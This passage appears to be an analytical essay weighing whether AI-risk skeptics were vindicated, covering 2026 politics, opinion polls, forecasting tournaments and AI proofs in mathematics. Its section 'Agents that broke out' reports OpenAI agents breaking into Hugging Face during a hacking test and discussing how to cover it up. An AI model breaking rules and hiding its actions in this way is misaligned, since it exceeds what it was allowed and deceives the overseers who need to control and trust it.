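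The attacks on Coxon began at once, and many concerned his character. Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot* reports that David Sacks told Fox the resignation was "a well-orchestrated media op" meant to frighten the public into accepting a government takeover of AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) also quotes him calling it "orchestrated". If Coxon was acting on somebody's orders, his sacrifice would no longer show that he was sincere, so his critics had a reason to prefer that story.

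Coxon's most careful defender on this point, Marcus (2026), thinks he is wrong about extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus complained that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Someone had described him as an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to say what people at the two companies believed, but much less well placed to say what AI would do to the world. Few of the interviews made this sensible distinction.

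Marcus told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He expects superintelligence eventually, but says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile machine would go from wanting to kill everybody to doing it. He also thinks a decade of warnings about extinction has mainly made the leading AI companies richer. He lists the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which he had signed, among the doomers' publicity successes.

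Newport went further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or even whether it is possible. In his view, making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and the idea that they will redesign themselves is a rhetorical crutch that futurists have used since the 1960s. Yet he called for intervention against OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that employees who would risk killing everyone to pursue their vision were "far too weird" for anyone to expect them to act reasonably.

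Newport wanted outside control over the leading laboratories, which was close to what Coxon wanted, but he thought people who shared Coxon's fears were strange. Marcus also sees real dangers in AI and in the companies' power. By September 2026 a prominent skeptic could dismiss extinction as a fantasy without offering reassurance about the industry.

### From "hand-wringing" to an accord

The American government had spent much of 2025 distancing itself from AI safety. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, little more than a year after the Bletchley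 summit.

The policy was less dismissive of AI risk than the speeches. Officials could fund research that people concerned about AI wanted, as long as they did not voice that concern themselves. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about removing regulations and building data centers, but a summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* also lists biosecurity, evaluations of AI systems, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

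Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay drew the harshest language yet. On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. This good question was awkward for Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of wanting regulation for its own profit.

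Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that Trump had grouped AI risk with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. That gave his supporters a familiar reason to distrust the warnings without looking at what AI agents had done. The same day, Trump called Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview in Los Angeles and told thousands of executives and investors over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

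Talking Points Memo called Trump's enthusiasm for AI increasingly rare even in his own party. House Speaker Mike Johnson voiced mild caution, though he wanted AI companies to regulate themselves. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was due to appear with Coxon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to call for tighter controls. Barack Obama told Democrats that AI would be one of his central issues if he were running for president.

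On 29 September, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves tougher federal rules possible.

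The administration adopted a weak version of what people worried about AI had asked for, but it did not start treating them as sensible. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility, while Amodei, whom many of the president's supporters still saw as a villain, called the accord only "a start".

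Investors seemed to care less about respectability. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to avoid lawsuits. Still, lawyers had now included human extinction in a share offering, alongside ordinary business risks.

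### Opinion and headlines

Newspapers reported that month that the public was frightened of AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, and two days later Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a *Politico* poll with a similar result. "Terrified" was probably too strong. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which seems to cover the same poll, reported that about two thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk". At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that an even larger majority was concerned.

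The headlines make this look like a sudden change, but most Americans had endorsed the extinction statement three years earlier. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, had YouGov put its exact words to 1,001 voters in July 2023:

| When | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70 percent |
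| Mid-September 2026 | They fear AI could end humanity | 63 percent |
| Late September 2026 | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73 percent |

These questions differ too much to show a trend. A person can agree that somebody should work on a danger without being worried enough to fear it. But anyone who read only the September polls could not tell whether concern had risen.

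YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42 percent to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. About a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so without a change among moderates, the 19-point rise would add only about 5 points to the national figure. Because the two polls are three years apart, they can't show how much of the rise came before Coxon resigned.

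In 2023, concern about AI was not clearly associated with either party, but it later gained more standing among Democrats than among Republicans. By the week after Trump's posts, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The posts may have widened that gap, but his administration had been arguing against AI regulation since early 2025, which could have influenced conservatives earlier.

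Even worried people did not necessarily want what Coxon wanted. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans favored slowing AI development but not stopping it. Transformer notes that when a 2025 poll asked people to rank their worries about AI, every demographic group ranked extinction last. In the Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, 73 percent were concerned about human survival, but people were much more worried that other people would use AI to do harm.

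## Whether events bore out the skeptics

People worried about AI risk were taken more seriously in late 2026 than in 2014, but that doesn't show that they had been right. If events had kept proving the skeptics right, the skeptics would have earned their reputation for good judgment. Whether events did so depends on which forecast is being judged. The two sides disagreed about what AI would be able to do, whether AI systems would behave dangerously, and whether catastrophe would follow. People often judge these questions together, treating a chatbot's failure to count the letters in "strawberry" as a reason not to fear extinction and an AI system's mathematical proof as a reason to fear it.

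A writer can also easily get any result by choosing the examples. The fairest evidence comes from groups whose members all answered the same questions in advance, since nobody picked the members for having been right or wrong. Individual forecasts are worth checking if the person was prominent in the dispute and events up to December 2026 could settle the forecast, provided the list includes a success and a failure from each side. Because a list balanced this way can't show which side did better, that judgment has to rest mainly on the groups.

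### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is the best record of group forecasts from before ChatGPT. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of events involving AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The superforecasters were more skeptical about AI risk than the AI experts, with a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance of extinction from AI, compared with the experts' 3 percent.

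By the second half of 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four concerned AI's abilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
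| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models produced them all. If they had been, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and anyone who had trusted the groups equally should now trust the experts far more about AI progress. Because the results overlap, the evidence favors the experts by a factor somewhere between two and 65, probably closer to two.

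Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

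Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple computer rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. A skeptic who says that things mostly stay the same is therefore using a rule that is good in general but failed badly on AI.

### People who gave dates

The same pattern is harder to see among individuals, because a prominent person can be badly wrong in either direction:

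| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 AAAI fellows in Etzioni's 2016 survey | Nobody expected superintelligence within ten years | It had not arrived by March 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Chatbots could explain this within about a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | By 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks, and hundreds of millions of people would use chatbots | Both happened |
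| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | It wasn't by July 2025 |

The fellows deserve credit for their answer. LeCun's mistake was more serious than getting a date wrong, because he thought the method itself could not work. He said even an imaginary "GPT-5000" would fail.

Musk also wrote in November 2014, in an online comment that soon disappeared, that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later AI had caused plenty of harm, but none of the kind he had warned about. Some of his allies would say he was only two years early, given what AI agents did in 2026, but that was still outside the limit he had set.

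Worried people also raised an alarm over a model that turned out to be fairly harmless. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared that people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the model. Two young researchers had already built and published a similar one that summer, so OpenAI's caution probably prevented very little. The warning was more accurate about later models, which people did use to produce spam and fake news.

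### Mathematics in 2026

In August and September 2025 the institute asked LEAP, a standing panel, whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000. The 277 experts who answered this round included computer scientists, economists and people from industry. Their median estimates in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

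About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics and noted that mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A computer checked the proof, and independent checks confirmed it.

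An event that happens despite a 10 percent forecast doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. But the panel's miss was in the same direction as all four of the tournament's misses, and experts who keep being surprised by the same thing should expect to be surprised again. Even accurate reporting soon went out of date. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* correctly reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, but the hypothesis was proved within three months.

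One stricter forecast is still open. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI to work independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude, so his proof would not count. This is a real difference, but people who thought AI was "autocomplete" in 2023 did not base that view on whether a person guided it.

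These results are strong evidence against skeptics' claims that language models couldn't reason or that progress was about to stop. They are weaker evidence against Brooks's view that a dangerous machine would need dexterity and an understanding of people, since a proof demonstrates neither. They also don't refute Newport's claim in September that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, because an AI can be superhuman at proofs and still be poor at other things. But one of his readers objected that this claim would have sounded more reasonable in 2024, which is about right. Skeptics can still say that the remaining gaps are large, but it has become much harder to say with confidence which ones AI won't close.

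The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues more generally that forecasts of superintelligence by 2030 are baseless, because nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than us. If anyone could, they would have built it already. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this standard nobody could ever forecast an invention. He cites a passage by Nassim Taleb about a Stone Age planner who could not predict the wheel without already knowing how to make one.

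Häggström is right about this, as the tournament shows. In 2022 nobody could have written down the operations that would win an Olympiad gold medal, but an expert who gave it an 8.6 percent chance was closer than a superforecaster who gave it 2.3 percent. Hattiangadi's argument works better as a warning about dates, because someone who extends a trend without knowing what drives it won't know when it is about to stop.

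In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that skeptics can still reasonably have doubts about how fast AI will improve itself and change the world. But he thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that worried people are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction. He also says that because none of these arguments is conclusive, the possibility that the skeptics are wrong should weigh heavily in what societies decide.

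### Agents that broke out

Neither side made many dated forecasts about dangerous behavior, so events can only be compared with their arguments. People worried about AI risk argued from instrumental convergence that a system might seek power whatever its task. LeCun answered that it wouldn't unless engineers built in a drive to dominate.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and discussed how to cover it up. According to Newport, OpenAI was trying to do well on a hacking test. The agents broke rules while carrying out a task, and nobody had given them a drive to dominate. This is much closer to what people worried about AI risk had described.

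Newport calls the experiment reckless. He points out that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with minimal problems, and that OpenAI had added dangerous features to its agents and removed restrictions. This is a good reason not to assume that agents in ordinary use behave the same way, especially since news coverage favors break-ins over routine programming. But LeCun had thought that engineers would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless to build a dangerous machine, and Newport's account does little to defend him because it describes OpenAI building one.

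The incidents also fell well short of the worst fears about AI. The agents did not permanently escape human control, and people found out what they had done. Nothing publicly known shows that they were pursuing aims of their own beyond the test. Jerry Kaplan, an AI veteran and skeptic, discussed the incidents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and was still unpersuaded by the doomers in October.

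The misbehavior counts against anyone who said AI systems wouldn't deceive people or break out of their limits unless someone designed them to. It counts much less against someone who expected such behavior but thought people would catch it in time, though that person now has to explain why OpenAI didn't catch it sooner.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a more recent picture of informed opinion, though both of its relevant 2026 surveys came before the Hugging Face break-in and the autumn's mathematics. In April and May the panel forecast when AGI would exist, meaning a commercial AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the price. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming AGI is built, *Experts and Superforecasters Update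 Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median year as 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

That is much later than AI companies expect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A skeptic can fairly cite the panel against anyone who claims that experts agree superintelligence will arrive by 2028.

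But the panel may be repeating the tournament's mistake. In the spring survey, it also forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

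The superforecasters, who forecast for a living or as a hobby and track their accuracy, have changed their minds the most. In 2022 they expected less of AI than the experts did, but they have since moved toward the side that was right about capability. By the spring of 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, and they thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Their ratings of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 had also risen about twice as much as the experts' in nine months.

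They did not move all the way to expecting a catastrophe. In May and June the panel estimated the chance of a disaster, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers for two different speeds of progress:

| Chance of such a catastrophe | If AI progress by 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
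|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| By 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| By 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

These figures are for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, while the 3 percent and 0.38 percent from 2022 are for extinction, so a direct comparison can't show that concern rose. The newer figures also depend on what respondents imagined. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) argued that the panel's "slow progress" scenario already described something close to AGI, which left no option for people who expected much less. If so, the 2 percent might be too high for a world in which AI stalls. This objection was more persuasive in 2025 than a year later.

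The panel was far less reassuring about smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The general public was less worried and put the chance at 35 percent.

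### Why survival so far says little

The fact that AI has not killed everyone is almost no evidence for the skeptics, because most worried people did not expect it to have happened yet. Suppose someone in 2022 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 50 percent, with the same risk every year. The yearly risk would be about 0.9 percent, and the chance of surviving the first four years would be 96.5 percent. An observer who initially thought this forecaster and one who saw no risk were equally likely to be right should now give the worried forecaster a 49 percent chance of being right.

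Anyone who predicted extinction by 2025 was wrong, but we can learn very little about the accuracy of forecasts for the whole century until late in the century. The skeptics' long run of correct forecasts that the world wouldn't end this year also tells us very little, because someone who knew nothing about AI could have built the same record by repeating that forecast every year.

### Bregman's two groups

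In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026), published on 11 November, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman asks readers to imagine two groups of experts. One says reasonable things and has been wrong for a decade, while the other says things that sound insane and has been right. Bregman used to listen to the reasonable people, and when he met young researchers working on the danger of rogue AI, he thought they were wasting their talent. Then he looked up what each side had predicted, and he now thinks we should believe the people who sound insane.

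The argument has some merit. The complaint about standing is that audiences judged people by how they sounded, and Bregman wants them to judge by results. He also offers a plausible explanation for why the worried group did well, which is that they looked at a graph of AI progress and assumed the line would keep going up. In the tournament, a computer rule that did much the same was at least as accurate as the typical forecaster.

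Bregman's choice of examples is much weaker. To represent the skeptics he uses Ed Zitron, a writer who has repeatedly predicted the collapse of the AI business. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions, and by Bregman's count all but one were wrong. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (Luu) takes its worked example from a 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22 percent the next year. Zitron's record is terrible, but much of it is about business, and he is not the skeptic whom anyone worried about extinction most needs to answer.

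Bregman represents the worried side with Kokotajlo, one of its best forecasters. If he had compared Musk with the AAAI fellows instead, the same method would have led him to the opposite conclusion. In 2022, Luu had checked the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for extending graphs of progress, and found them mostly wrong too.

Bregman also relies on *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario whose lead author was Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Kokotajlo's group estimates that the world is running five months ahead of the scenario. METR, the evaluation nonprofit, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with most of the speedup due to AI. This is impressive support for the early chapters. But *AI 2027* was offered as a plausible course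 of events, not as a confident prediction, and the events in its frightening chapters are still in the future. They depend on things the graph doesn't show, such as whether an AI system would want to kill people, whether anyone would notice its plans, and whether governments would act. *AI 2027* also made political predictions, including that China would nationalize its AI research. Traders gave that a 13 percent chance in the prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*

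A person can read the graph very well and still know little about any of this, much as Marcus had said of Coxon. Nvidia's shareholders also bet on the rising line and made a lot of money, but that doesn't make them experts on biological weapons.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' scores on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. This counts somewhat against Bregman, but the scores covered hydrogen and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and he could reply that only accuracy about AI matters. The more worried group did do better on the four AI questions, though a comparison of two groups on four questions is weak evidence.

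Still, it would be wrong to say that forecasts of capability have nothing to do with catastrophe. Many skeptics were unworried precisely because they thought powerful AI was centuries away. They have lost that reason, or most of it, and need another one. The panel's figures give an idea of how much this should matter. Leave out the middle scenario, and take someone who thought rapid progress had a 10 percent chance. With the panel's medians, their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be

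0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 percent.

If the events of 2026 raised these skeptics' estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would more than double, to 6 percent, but they would still think it very unlikely. Skeptics who were unworried because they trusted people to keep control would change their minds less, and would learn more from the agents at Hugging Face than from the Riemann hypothesis.

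That also suggests a better version of Bregman's argument. Some of the people who were right about capability had also explained, years in advance, why a system with an ordinary task might deceive its makers. Their success in anticipating deception bears more directly on the risk of catastrophe than any benchmark forecast does, but it doesn't show that people would fail to stop a more capable system.

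Other replies to Bregman miss the point. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds it absurd that someone who expects armageddon tells people to call their representatives, protest and donate to safety organizations. But people who feared nuclear war also wrote to their senators, and mild advice is not evidence that a danger is small.

The next large batch of tournament questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the domain experts put it at 9 percent. Once the questions are scored, the institute can check again whether accurate forecasters are more worried than inaccurate ones.
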